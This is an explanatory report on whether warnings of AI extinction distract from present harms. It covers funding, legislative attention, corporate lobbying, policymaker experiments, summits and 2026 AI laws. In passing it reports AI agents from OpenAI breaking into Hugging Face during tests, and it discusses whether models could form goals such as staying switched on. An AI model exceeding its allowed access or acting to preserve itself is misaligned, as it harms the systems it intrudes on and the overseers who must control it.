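Groups that work on present harms have also kept raising money. In August 2023, three months after the statement on extinction, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years. Ford's 2021 grant to the group was $570,000 over five years, so the annual amount almost quadrupled. In 2026, AI Now and the DAIR Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded, each got $500,000 from Humanity AI, according to Causeartist. These grants rule out the most pessimistic version of the claim, that donors abandon such groups, but they don't show how much the groups would have raised if nobody had talked about extinction.

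AI safety and AI ethics may be less able to share researchers than money. A young computer scientist can usually take only one job, and a billion dollars for AI safety will pay for a lot of jobs. Safety and ethics had almost equal shares of the papers that Roytburg and Miller collected up to 2025, but most of the new money arrived after that. If talk of extinction does reduce research on present harms, the effect will probably appear first in where new graduates go to work.

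### Lawmakers' time

Extinction risk and present harms probably compete most for lawmakers' time, because a legislature has limited hours, but this is also where there is the least evidence. Joy Buolamwini argued in 2023 that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones shifts "legislative attention" as well as resources.

In reply, Swoboda and colleagues point out that President Biden's executive order on AI, issued five months after the statement on extinction, dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. They also note that in 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills about deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models, partly because he thought it didn't address the dangers of smaller ones.

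These examples show that politicians had not forgotten about present harms, but talk of extinction may still have taken time away from them. The California legislature had already passed the bill that Newsom vetoed, and members and their staff could have spent that time on something else. The bills on deepfakes, privacy and workers' rights that members of Congress introduced in the second half of 2023, which some people have cited, are weak evidence of where attention went, because introducing a bill is easy and most bills never advance. A better measure would be the hours of hearings, or the number of staff assigned to each subject, before and after the spring of 2023.

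The clearest case of crowding out is the AI Safety Summit that Britain held in November 2023. Of its four discussions about risks, three concerned subjects related to existential risk and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers said that other international bodies and national governments were already dealing with present harms. Swoboda and colleagues find this reasonable, since climate summits also concentrate on global warming and leave air pollution to others. But biased software and the exploitation of data workers are international problems too, and Britain chose what world leaders would discuss during the two days.

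Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and a well-known critic of AI hype, used to accept the distraction argument but said in 2025 that he had been wrong. He had worried about how talk of extinction would affect groups that lobby governments, as well as individual opinions. He now thinks that since Biden's order, campaigners for safety and for ethics have often benefited from each other's work, though they are generally unwilling to cooperate. Some people on the safety side have the reverse complaint, that American officials who dislike rules against biased output have come to distrust anything called "AI safety", including work on extinction.

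### Do the two concerns help each other?

Perhaps hearing about one danger of AI makes people more worried about the others. A reader who learns that engineers cannot fully control a chatbot has a new reason to doubt that it will judge job applicants fairly.

The rise of 0.18 points in Hoes and Gilardi's first study fits this idea, but it rests on the capability question that they later found ambiguous, and the effect shrank when they repeated the study. A small survey of students, which Daniel Friedrich ran for a four-week course project in 2023, also fits the idea. He made AI safety more prominent in some students' minds before asking about both kinds of problem, and those students were more supportive of solving AI ethics problems. Across the whole sample, students who worried more about one kind of problem also tended to worry more about the other. Friedrich concluded that the two causes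 are "memetic allies, rather than rivals".

A student project is weak support for such a general conclusion, because students are not typical of the public and may have guessed what the survey was about. The correlation is even less informative than the experiment. Some people are more anxious than others, or dislike technology, or tick high numbers on every question, and any of these tendencies would make the two worries go together without either causing the other. The correlation is also compatible with distraction, since the students who care most about both problems still have to decide which one to work on.

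Concern about present harms could also affect how people respond to warnings of extinction. Lichtenberg thinks anger about data centres helped Coxon's warning to spread, and Engagious put familiar complaints first in its script because it expected them to make the later warnings easier to believe. One group in Hoes and Gilardi's study read headlines about immediate harms, which offers a way to test this. Their article charts how that group rated existential risks, but it reports coefficients only for the extinction headlines.

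## Do extinction warnings serve AI companies?

In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX said that AI could threaten humanity's existence and called for a slowdown. Many critics concluded that such warnings must be good for business. They accuse the companies of using the warnings to advertise their products, shift blame from themselves to machines, and shape the laws meant to restrain them. Each accusation needs its own evidence, because a warning that attracts investors could still lead to laws the company opposes.

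### Warnings as advertising

Lee Vinsel, who studies science and technology at Virginia Tech, coined "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". A critic who accepts a company's exaggerated claims about its product, and adds only that the product is terrible, helps spread the exaggeration. The socialist writer Richard Seymour applies the idea to extinction warnings in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). In his view, a machine that could destroy the world also sounds worth an enormous share of the world's money.

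Timnit Gebru thinks the warnings and the promises are part of the same sales pitch. She told Duran that the "coded message" is that AI will bring utopia if "the good guys" control it and an apocalypse if they don't. This would explain why people who say they fear AI keep building it. It also fits OpenAI's history fairly well, since its founders started it in 2015 partly so that Google, which had bought DeepMind, wouldn't develop advanced AI alone.

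OpenAI has gained publicity from caution. In February 2019 it withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, saying that people might use it to mass-produce misleading text. Newspapers described the model as too dangerous to release. Nine months later OpenAI released the full version and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

The companies' advertisements, however, don't mention extinction. OpenAI's 2025 Super Bowl commercial presented AI as a successor to fire and the wheel, and Anthropic's commercial a year later made fun of advertising in chatbots. A critic could answer that the warnings are meant for investors and governments, not people choosing a chatbot.

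It is hard to tell how investors react to the warnings. Lennard (2026) acknowledges in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that AI shares fell during September's warnings. Two months later Anthropic raised more than $81 billion on the stock market, and In These Times' *The Superintelligence Racket* reports that the banks involved were collecting $550 million in fees. Investors may have bought the shares because of the warnings, despite them or without thinking about them. Anthropic's fast-growing sales are a simpler explanation than the warnings.

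Gebru also said on 5 November that the companies were using the danger as an excuse not to go public. That might be true of OpenAI, which put off its listing, but Anthropic went public two weeks later.

### Blaming the machine

Gebru considers it more important that such warnings help companies escape blame than that they work as advertising. In a 2026 interview with the Chinese news outlet The Paper (澎湃新闻), *专访｜“随机鹦鹉”论文作者、谷歌前AI伦理负责人格布鲁*, she said that talk of a super-powerful runaway model had turned attention away from OpenAI's failure to isolate its tests. She worries that companies will use the same excuse when a chatbot says something dangerous to a child. She and her co-authors objected to the 2023 pause letter partly for the same reason.

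Companies do sometimes try to avoid responsibility by blaming their software. After Air Canada's chatbot gave a grieving customer wrong advice about discounted fares, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024 and ordered Air Canada to pay. The airline had not issued any warnings about extinction, so companies evidently don't need such warnings to blame their software.

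OpenAI's support for a bill in Illinois is better evidence for Gebru's argument. WIRED reported in April 2026 that the bill would protect developers of the most advanced models from liability for some disasters, including those that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people. The protection would apply only if the developer had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI had warned the public about catastrophes, and under this bill it might not have to pay for one. Anthropic opposed the bill.

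Warnings can also make a company easier to sue. A negligence claim usually requires showing that the company could have foreseen the harm, which is hard for a company to deny after it has spent years warning about uncontrollable AI. Several states cited the Hugging Face break-in in their lawsuits against OpenAI despite talk of rogue models. In the experiment by Hou and colleagues, human-like descriptions of AI also made no noticeable difference to whom readers blamed.

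Gebru also warns that exaggeration persuades people to use AI where it isn't reliable enough. Her interviewer mentioned American news reports about a military AI system that wrongly identified a merchant ship as carrying nuclear material. The crew had prepared to board the ship before an officer discovered that AI had written the report. Gebru blamed the idea of a "machine god", and Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) likewise blames exaggerated claims about AI's abilities for its use in war and health care. But anyone who trusts a false report has overestimated the system's accuracy, and ordinary sales talk is more likely to have caused that mistake than warnings of extinction. People who give those warnings say that AI is capable and can't be trusted, which is a reason to check its reports.

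### Which rules do the companies want?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes, to its own advantage, the rules meant to restrain it. In 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen accused AI executives of attempting it. He borrowed a comparison from the economist Bruce Yandle, who had noticed that Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, while bootleggers supported them because they removed legal competitors. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are safety campaigners, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if only a few government-approved companies could build AI. His own firm invests in AI start-ups, so he also had a commercial interest in how AI is regulated.

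In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to the United States Senate that a government agency should license the most capable models. OpenAI could easily afford the lawyers and testers needed for a licence, but a small rival might not be able to.

Gebru makes almost the opposite accusation in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), saying that technology leaders are lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" to avoid being "liable through existing laws". Two days before that interview, Donald Trump and a group of executives had signed voluntary safety standards at the White House. Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs, AI Researcher Timnit Gebru*, names Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia among those present.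 Gebru told 澎湃新闻 that the ceremony looked like a performance. Two weeks earlier, in Common Dreams' *Advocates Say Last Thing That Should Be Allowed Is Letting Billionaire Tech* (2026), campaigners had argued that lawmakers should listen to independent experts instead of letting billionaires regulate themselves.

The voluntary standards don't look like an attempt to shut out small competitors. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* reports that AI start-up founders and their investors at San Francisco's Tech Week were delighted by the White House's hands-off approach.

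Andreessen thinks the warnings are meant to produce strict rules, and Gebru thinks they are meant to prevent them. A company could prefer no binding rules but, if it must have some, want rules that resemble what it already does. But if critics treat both support for a law and opposition to it as proof of capture, nothing the company does could count against their claim. Comparing what each company said about catastrophe with what it lobbied for is more useful.

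| Company | What its leaders said about catastrophe | What it did about binding rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Altman signed the 2023 statement on extinction | Asked the White House in 2025 to shield companies from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation |
| Google | Hassabis signed the 2023 statement | Asked for a federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models |
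| Anthropic | Amodei signed the 2023 statement | Opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws and endorsed California's 2025 safety law |
| Meta | Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist until late 2025, called fears of extinction nonsense | Lobbied for the ten-year ban and funded political committees that support candidates friendly to AI |

The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Google, Amazon and Microsoft supported the ten-year ban too. The Senate rejected it 99 to 1 in July 2025.

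Altman had also changed his mind about licences. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before companies could release powerful AI would be disastrous for America's lead. Yet Democracy Now!'s *Should U.N. Help Set Global AI Rules?* (2026) reports that he and Amodei urged the United Nations Security Council in September 2026 to adopt international standards. Supporting an international agreement that may take years burdens a company very little now, whereas a state law can impose duties within months. OpenAI and Google responded to the laws that were close to passing much more like companies trying to avoid regulation than companies seeking it.

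Anthropic is the exception. It endorsed a California law that requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The law's heaviest requirements apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so it doesn't keep small rivals out. Anthropic already published a safety plan, so complying cost it less than it cost a competitor without one. This gives Anthropic an advantage, but a small one compared with the protected market that Andreessen described.

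Amodei's proposal for a joint slowdown deserves more suspicion. If the leading companies agreed to slow down, none would have to fear losing its place to the others, and competition law is normally meant to stop such agreements. The proposal would be easier to trust if outsiders set the rules and newcomers could join on equal terms.

### Political money

The industry's political donations are further evidence against the idea that extinction warnings are a plan to obtain strict laws. Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. It launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges from donors including Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who gave as an individual. It opposes what it considers excessive state regulation. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had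 sponsored a bill requiring the largest AI developers to guard against catastrophic harm.

In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. Leading the Future had started with at least five times as much, and OpenAI's president was helping to fund its opposition to laws on catastrophic risk. That makes it less likely that OpenAI had been warning of catastrophe in order to get such laws.

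OpenAI's leaders say the danger is grave, but the company has tried to weaken or avoid several laws meant to reduce it. Some of its executives may sincerely believe that a patchwork of state laws would do more harm than good. Even so, the laws a company accepts are better evidence than its speeches of how seriously it takes its own warnings.

### People with nothing to sell

Phillips, replying to critics on the left, points out that "The Boy Who Cried Wolf" doesn't teach that wolves don't exist. Past false predictions of doom, such as the fear that a particle collider would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth, are a reason to check the evidence for the next one. He also notes that many people who call for stronger precautions are academics, regulators and whistleblowers. He cites Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, who doesn't sell AI. Bailey was warning about the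 banking system, however, so his warning supports Phillips's claim that AI could be very dangerous but not the claim that it could kill everyone.

Some people have acted against their financial interests to give their warnings. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth as a result. OpenAI later dropped its threat to take the shares away. Coxon gave up a chance at Anthropic shares.

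Alex Turner is perhaps the hardest case for the critics to explain. He says he left Google DeepMind over autonomous weapons, a complaint about how a company chose to use its technology, but he still ranks the risk of extinction higher. Someone who resigns over a company's conduct is not obviously protecting it when he warns about extinction.

Gebru doubts that people in this field are as independent as they seem. She told 澎湃新闻 that METR, one of the organisations that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, has the same kind of funders and moves in the same social circles as the companies. She named Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round. Dustin Moskovitz, who funds much AI safety research, was another early investor in Anthropic. These connections are a good reason to add experienced cybersecurity auditors from outside the group, as Gebru proposes. They could also help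 a mistaken belief spread, but sharing a mistaken belief is different from running a marketing campaign.

She would also disregard what people from these companies say unless they publish their data and code for other scientists to check. That standard is sensible for claims that models have begun to improve themselves, but it would exclude too much as a general rule. Karen Hao's account of OpenAI relies heavily on interviews with people who worked there, and lawyers in the Tumbler Ridge case rely on what OpenAI's safety staff allegedly told their managers.

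Meta and the investors behind Leading the Future, on the other hand, would save money if lawmakers dismissed catastrophic risk. If a financial interest were enough to discredit a warning, it would also discredit their reassurances.

### Sincere, useful or true?

Lennard writes that, whatever the executives believe, talk of existential risk is "a highly convenient way to not address" the known harms of AI. She finds the timing suspicious because the warnings came when opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. But the warnings also came days after Coxon's resignation and weeks after the break-in, and those events explain the timing at least as well. There is also no measurable sign that September's warnings distracted people from the known harms.

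Philip Ball, a science writer, thinks the executives have persuaded themselves. He argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that Silicon Valley has spent years promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and that the men now seem to believe it. Journalists then assume that whoever builds AI must know best what it will do. Ball (2026) goes further in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, saying that working in the industry makes commentators less reliable.

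Building a model and predicting the fate of a civilisation do require different skills, but outsiders are not always better at forecasting AI. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and systems from two AI companies reached it in 2025.

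Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also believes the executives are sincere, though he admits there is "a bunch of reason to be cynical about them". His institute wants to stop what these companies are doing, so he has little reason to flatter them.

Whether executives are sincere or profit from extinction warnings doesn't determine whether AI could kill everyone. Companies that sell burglar alarms profit from fear of burglars, but the danger of burglary is still real. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus separates these questions better than most. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he calls the extinction scenario for 2030 a fantasy, but he also defends Coxon against personal attacks and values Coxon's posts as evidence of what people inside the companies think.

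One argument in Jacobin's article does bear on whether the warnings are true. Seymour says that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat. He accepts that researchers can describe its behaviour in terms of goals to help predict it, but thinks they are wrong to treat those goals as causes that could generate new ones, such as staying switched on. If he were right, much of the usual case for loss of control would fail. Yet a badly wired thermostat can still overheat a house, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face whether or not they had goals in his sense. The danger depends on what a system does without being told to, and researchers can study that without settling whether it has goals of its own.

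### Present harms as public relations

Companies can use messages about social harms in all the same ways as extinction warnings. In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. That prospect threatens workers, but it also gives employers a reason to buy the product, probably a better one than the risk of extinction does. Campaigners who repeat the forecast without checking it are spreading criti-hype about jobs.

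Vinsel's original essay was largely about critics like these. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* cites the writer Cory Doctorow, who mocks the idea that Meta has a "mind-control ray". Meta's investors like to hear that it can make people buy anything, and critics who accuse it of controlling minds support the same claim. According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel has since complained that academics who denounce technology's harms often study fashionable inventions that few people use yet and neglect technologies that are hurting people now.

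The distraction hypothesis can be convenient for companies too. Swoboda and colleagues mention Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, who said that AI's current problems deserved full attention and doubted more speculative predictions. At Britain's AI summit, Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, contrasted doomsday scenarios with "immediate" and "tangible" risks. Both men may have been sincere, but laws about catastrophic risk might have restricted their companies.

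Leading the Future has also used a social-harms message. Its affiliate attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data-analysis company whose software helps the American government find and deport immigrants. One of Leading the Future's backers co-founded Palantir. Bores says he left the company because of its deportation work.

Companies can also help write rules about present harms. In January 2026, OpenAI and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media merged the child-safety measures that each had proposed to California voters. OpenAI was then facing lawsuits over the deaths of teenagers who had used ChatGPT. The text of a proposal is better evidence of its merits than the names of its backers. OpenAI's involvement doesn't show that the measure was weak, just as Anthropic's support doesn't discredit California's safety law.

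However, present harms have already cost technology companies large sums. Democracy Now!'s *As Meta Agrees to $17B Settlement, Now Is the Time to Regulate* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay between $12 billion and $17.1 billion to settle accusations from 47 states and other jurisdictions that it had deliberately made its social media addictive to children. Executives therefore have a financial reason to prefer discussing a disaster for which they cannot yet be sued, but they have an equally good reason to oppose laws that would require them to spend money preventing it.

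## How do policymakers respond to each framing?

Legislators have written more binding rules about AI's social harms than about catastrophe, but it is unclear whether this is because they find social harms more convincing. Party loyalties, shocking events and rivalry with China have also shaped the laws, and the best experiment on politicians did not test a warning of catastrophe.

### An e-mail to every state legislator

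*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) describes an experiment on more than 7,300 American state legislative offices. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to send each office one of six e-mails, chosen at random, with an invitation to an online seminar about AI policy.

Some e-mails told a story, some offered expert information with a fact sheet, and the rest, the comparison group, only described the think tank. The e-mails also differed in whether they emphasised ethics or economic and international competition. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of face-recognition software, and another was about the rivalry between the United States and China.

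Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone clicked on the story or fact sheet, or registered for or attended the seminar. Stories raised engagement by 34% relative to the comparison group, and expert information raised it by 28%. If 100 of every 1,000 offices in the comparison group had engaged, about 134 would have done so after a story and 128 after expert information. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective. The ethical and economic e-mails also did equally well, and they report that this was true in both parties.

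This result is encouraging for people who stress social harms, since a message about a wrongful arrest interested legislators as much as one about competition with China. But clicking a link takes little effort, and a curious assistant may have done it. The experiment shows which messages got attention, but not whether anyone later sponsored a bill or changed a vote. It also took place a year before ChatGPT appeared. Offices in states that had not yet passed laws on AI were more likely to engage, and far fewer states lack such laws today.

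None of the e-mails warned of extinction or loss of control, although legislators now hear such warnings regularly. Pluribus News describes CivAI, a non-profit that demonstrates AI's dangers to lawmakers and officials. Geoffrey Hinton had a keynote session at the 2026 meeting of America's state legislators, according to Tech Policy Press. Nobody seems to have measured what legislators did afterwards.

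### What Congress talked about

Politicians' own words are another measure of which framing they adopt. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared 4.9 million public Twitter posts about AI from 2017 to 2019 with 1,477 posts by members of Congress. He looked for three frames: AI's social and ethical effects, its value for innovation and the economy, and competition between countries.

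| Frame | Share of the public's posts about AI | Share of Congress's posts about AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ethics | 5% | 28% |
| Innovation | 19% | 28% |
| Competition | 4% | 13% |

Members of Congress mentioned ethics in a much larger share of their posts than the public did, and their attention to it grew over three years. This weakens the argument that politicians ignored social harms until voters complained.

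Schiff then tested whether Congress posted more about AI in weeks when the public did. Congress posted 22% more in weeks when public posts rose by one standard deviation, a fairly large but not unusual weekly change. The increase was 20% for posts about innovation, 13% for posts about ethics, which could have been due to chance, and 4% for posts about competition.

Schiff's conclusion that the public influences Congress only when it discusses innovation is stronger than his data support. The 13% figure for ethics amounts to about a quarter of a post per week, and so few posts can't reliably show whether the effect is zero, smaller than the one for innovation, or just as large. An outside event could also have prompted both the public and Congress to post in the same week. Schiff acknowledges that his method can't establish causes, and notes that a separate "AI safety" frame became popular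 only after the period his data cover.

### Where agreement between the parties breaks down

Politicians may accept that AI causes a problem and still vote against the remedy. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022. When asked to choose, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans said AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern that innovators should take more seriously, rather than a problem that would be fairly easy to address.

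The parties disagreed much more about particular uses of AI. Among Democrats, 51% thought the risks of police use outweighed the benefits, compared with 18% of Republicans. For autonomous weapons, the figures were 65% and 29%. Democrats were also more likely to choose formal government regulation over looser oversight (67%, compared with 38% of Republicans). Only about 2% of the legislators contacted took part, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

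Jacobson and colleagues also studied how four state laws passed. In 2019 Idaho considered a bill about software that estimates whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. Supporters first said the software could be racially biased, and the bill required proof that it was not. Opponents denied this or called the bias theoretical. The Republican sponsor then argued that nobody could see how the software weighed each factor. He dropped the requirement to prove fairness but kept the one to make the software's documents public, and the legislature passed the bill unanimously.

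A 2019 Illinois law, passed with support from both parties, required employers to tell applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyse video interviews. When legislators proposed in 2021 that some employers also report applicants' race, a group of Republicans voted against it. Colorado's 2021 law on discrimination by insurers' software passed on a party-line vote.

Legislators' response to the social-harms framing depends on which harm is raised. Secrecy and privacy can unite the parties, while race tends to divide them. The same cases suggest that winning broad support can mean weakening a bill, because Idaho's supporters gained votes by dropping the part that dealt with bias directly. Commercial interests may also explain Idaho's unanimity, since the software threatened companies that sell bail bonds and their trade association helped to draft the bill.

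Jacobson and colleagues studied only bills that became law, so their evidence can't show how often a divisive framing stops a bill from passing. It also ends in 2022. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of about 500 local elected officials in spring 2022 and about 500 more a year later. Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74% overall and from 43% to 68% among Republicans.

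ChatGPT's release between the surveys is the obvious explanation, although Hatz and colleagues can't rule out others. The officials mostly expected social harms, with 83% predicting more surveillance and 69% more misinformation. Democrats and Republicans expected similar harms but disagreed about policies, as the state legislators did. Over half the officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI.

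### From "safety" to "impact"

The names of the international AI summits changed along with their priorities. Britain held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, France an AI Action Summit in February 2025 and India an AI Impact Summit in February 2026.

At Bletchley, more than two dozen countries warned that AI had "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", according to the Atlantic Council. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI developers promised to test their models for weaknesses and publish plans for handling severe risks. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Samsung among these developers. The promises were voluntary, but California later made similar plans compulsory.

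RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* accuses the Paris organisers of replacing caution with "boosterism". The speeches and investment announcements fit that description better than the final statement, which called for inclusive and sustainable AI and mentioned workers and concentrated markets. The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement. CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, says they objected that it would slow innovation and do too little for security. US Vice President JD Vance told the summit he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety.

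The United States, Britain and China all endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi, which never uses the words "risk" or "safety", as CEPA points out. It doesn't mention discrimination or children either. It presents other social harms as opportunities, treating lost jobs as a need for "reskilling" and AI's demand for electricity as a reason to make it more efficient. Every initiative in the declaration is voluntary, which helps to explain why 87 countries endorsed it.

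Part of the apparent steady retreat from the technical-safety framing comes from who hosted each summit. Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) complain in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that each host sets the agenda. India wanted poorer countries to get access to AI, which is a reasonable priority for a country that isn't home to the leading companies. Attendance also grew, from 100 at Bletchley to more than 1,000 in Paris and 600,000 in New Delhi (Brookings, 2026), and a small meeting of specialists can agree on a warning more easily than a trade fair can. Switzerland will host in 2027 and the United Arab Emirates in 2028, and either could choose a different emphasis.

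### Two institutes get new names

Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute around the time of the Bletchley summit. Three days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as AI-aided weapons and cyberattacks, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It also gave the institute a team to work on crime, including the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse.

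The new name therefore excluded one social harm and included another that the government could treat as a crime. The institute's technical work changed less than one might expect. It still studies loss of control, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research.

The American change in June 2025 was more hostile to the previous approach. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained of regulation "under the guise of national security". The centre kept testing models for dangerous cyber and biological abilities. It also began to assess foreign competitors' models, and that September it reported that those from the Chinese company DeepSeek were less capable and less secure than American ones.

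### Security and the race with China

The security frame overlaps with the technical-safety framing because both include cyberattacks and weapons. But people worried about security usually want to keep a dangerous tool from criminals and hostile states, and may want their own government to have the best one, while people worried about loss of control think the tool is dangerous in anyone's hands.

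The competition frame does more to displace both framings of risk, because it makes delay the danger. At the United Nations in September 2026, Donald Trump said "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). He also rejected a "globalist scheme to control" AI. On this view, a law that slows American companies helps China, whether the law aims to prevent biased hiring or extinction. One answer is to slow both countries at once. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China's Communist Party, called that week for an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards.

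Some of America's strictest rules about AI came from these frames. Since October 2022 the government has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, mainly on the grounds that they could help its army. In 2023 President Biden used a 1950 law about defence production to order developers to report safety tests of their most powerful models. Neither rule has been very stable. Trump cancelled the order on his first day in office in January 2025, and that December he agreed to let Nvidia sell China a chip that the restrictions had blocked.

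### The laws compared

The framing behind a law is usually clear from the injury that triggers it and the people it protects.

| Law or bill | Main framing | What it requires or forbids | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, rules on uses of AI | Social harms | Bans some uses and sets conditions for others, such as hiring | Bans in force since February 2025; the European Commission proposed delaying many other rules |
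| EU AI Act, rules on the most capable models | Technical safety | Risk assessment, testing and reports of serious incidents | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Take It Down Act, United States | Social harms | Platforms must remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI fakes | Signed in May 2025; removal duty in force since May 2026 |
| SB 243, California | Social harms | Safeguards for companion chatbots, especially for children | In force since January 2026 |
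| SB 53, California | Technical safety | Published safety plans and incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Technical safety | Published safety plans and incident reports | Signed in December 2025; takes effect in January 2027 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, United States | Mostly technical safety | Ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced development | Proposed in September 2026; not law |

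The European Union's AI Act contains both framings because it grew in two stages. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted uses of AI by how much they threatened people's health, safety and rights. It banned a few, such as government systems for giving citizens a social score, and set conditions for software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. After ChatGPT appeared, legislators added duties for providers of general-purpose AI. Companies with the most capable models must look for "systemic" risks, which include loss of control, according to an official code of practice.

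In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the law's conditions for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, but it didn't propose a similar delay for the risk assessments of the most capable models. Companies complained most about the high-risk conditions, which cover thousands of ordinary businesses, while the rules on the most capable models affect only a handful of developers.

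California's SB 53 defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. A stricter bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to build a shutdown capability into their models and allowed the state to sue them over serious harm. SB 53 dropped both provisions and relied on disclosure. In New York, the legislature's version of the RAISE Act would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's.

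This resembles what happened in Idaho, where legislators gave up proof of fairness and settled for openness. The chatbot laws followed the same pattern. California passed SB 243 after the deaths of teenagers who had used chatbots. It requires companies to adopt a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind children every three hours that they are talking to a machine. People injured by a violation can sue. On the day he signed it, Newsom vetoed a stronger bill that would have barred children from many companion chatbots, because he thought it might amount to a ban.

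A bill's strictness seems to predict its fate at least as well as its framing does. Governors from the same party, under pressure from the same industry, signed modest bills on both social harms and technical safety, and rejected or weakened stricter ones.

### Which framing has produced more?

There are more laws on social harms than on technical safety, and they more often prohibit certain company practices. The Take It Down Act passed the House of Representatives by 409 votes to 2. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that discriminate. The technical-safety laws are newer and mostly require paperwork, although inspectors with the power to demand it can learn a great deal from it. Many people who fear human extinction from AI want limits on how capable AI systems may become, but none of the enacted laws in the table sets one.

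But only some social harms win policymakers' support. Protecting children is politically safer than preventing discrimination. In December 2025 Trump ordered his officials to challenge state AI laws, singling out Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already postponed. He also asked for a national law that would override state rules, except those on child safety. When the Senate rejected the ten-year ban on state AI laws, one of the decisive objections came from Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, who said the ban would leave children and musicians unprotected.

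People who stress social harms also had the advantage of existing law. Discrimination was illegal long before AI, so legislators only have to extend old rules to a new tool, but they had no similar statute to extend to software that escapes human control. The number of laws is therefore a poor measure of how persuasive each framing is.

### The bills of 2026

Congress has been slower than the states, but the proposals before it became stronger during 2026. In June, a Republican and a Democrat in the House drafted a bill that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". In September, two months after the Hugging Face break-in, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described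 a draft that would also override state laws. It would, however, give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block the release of unsafe models.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further. Their bill's official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written safety rules. People who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

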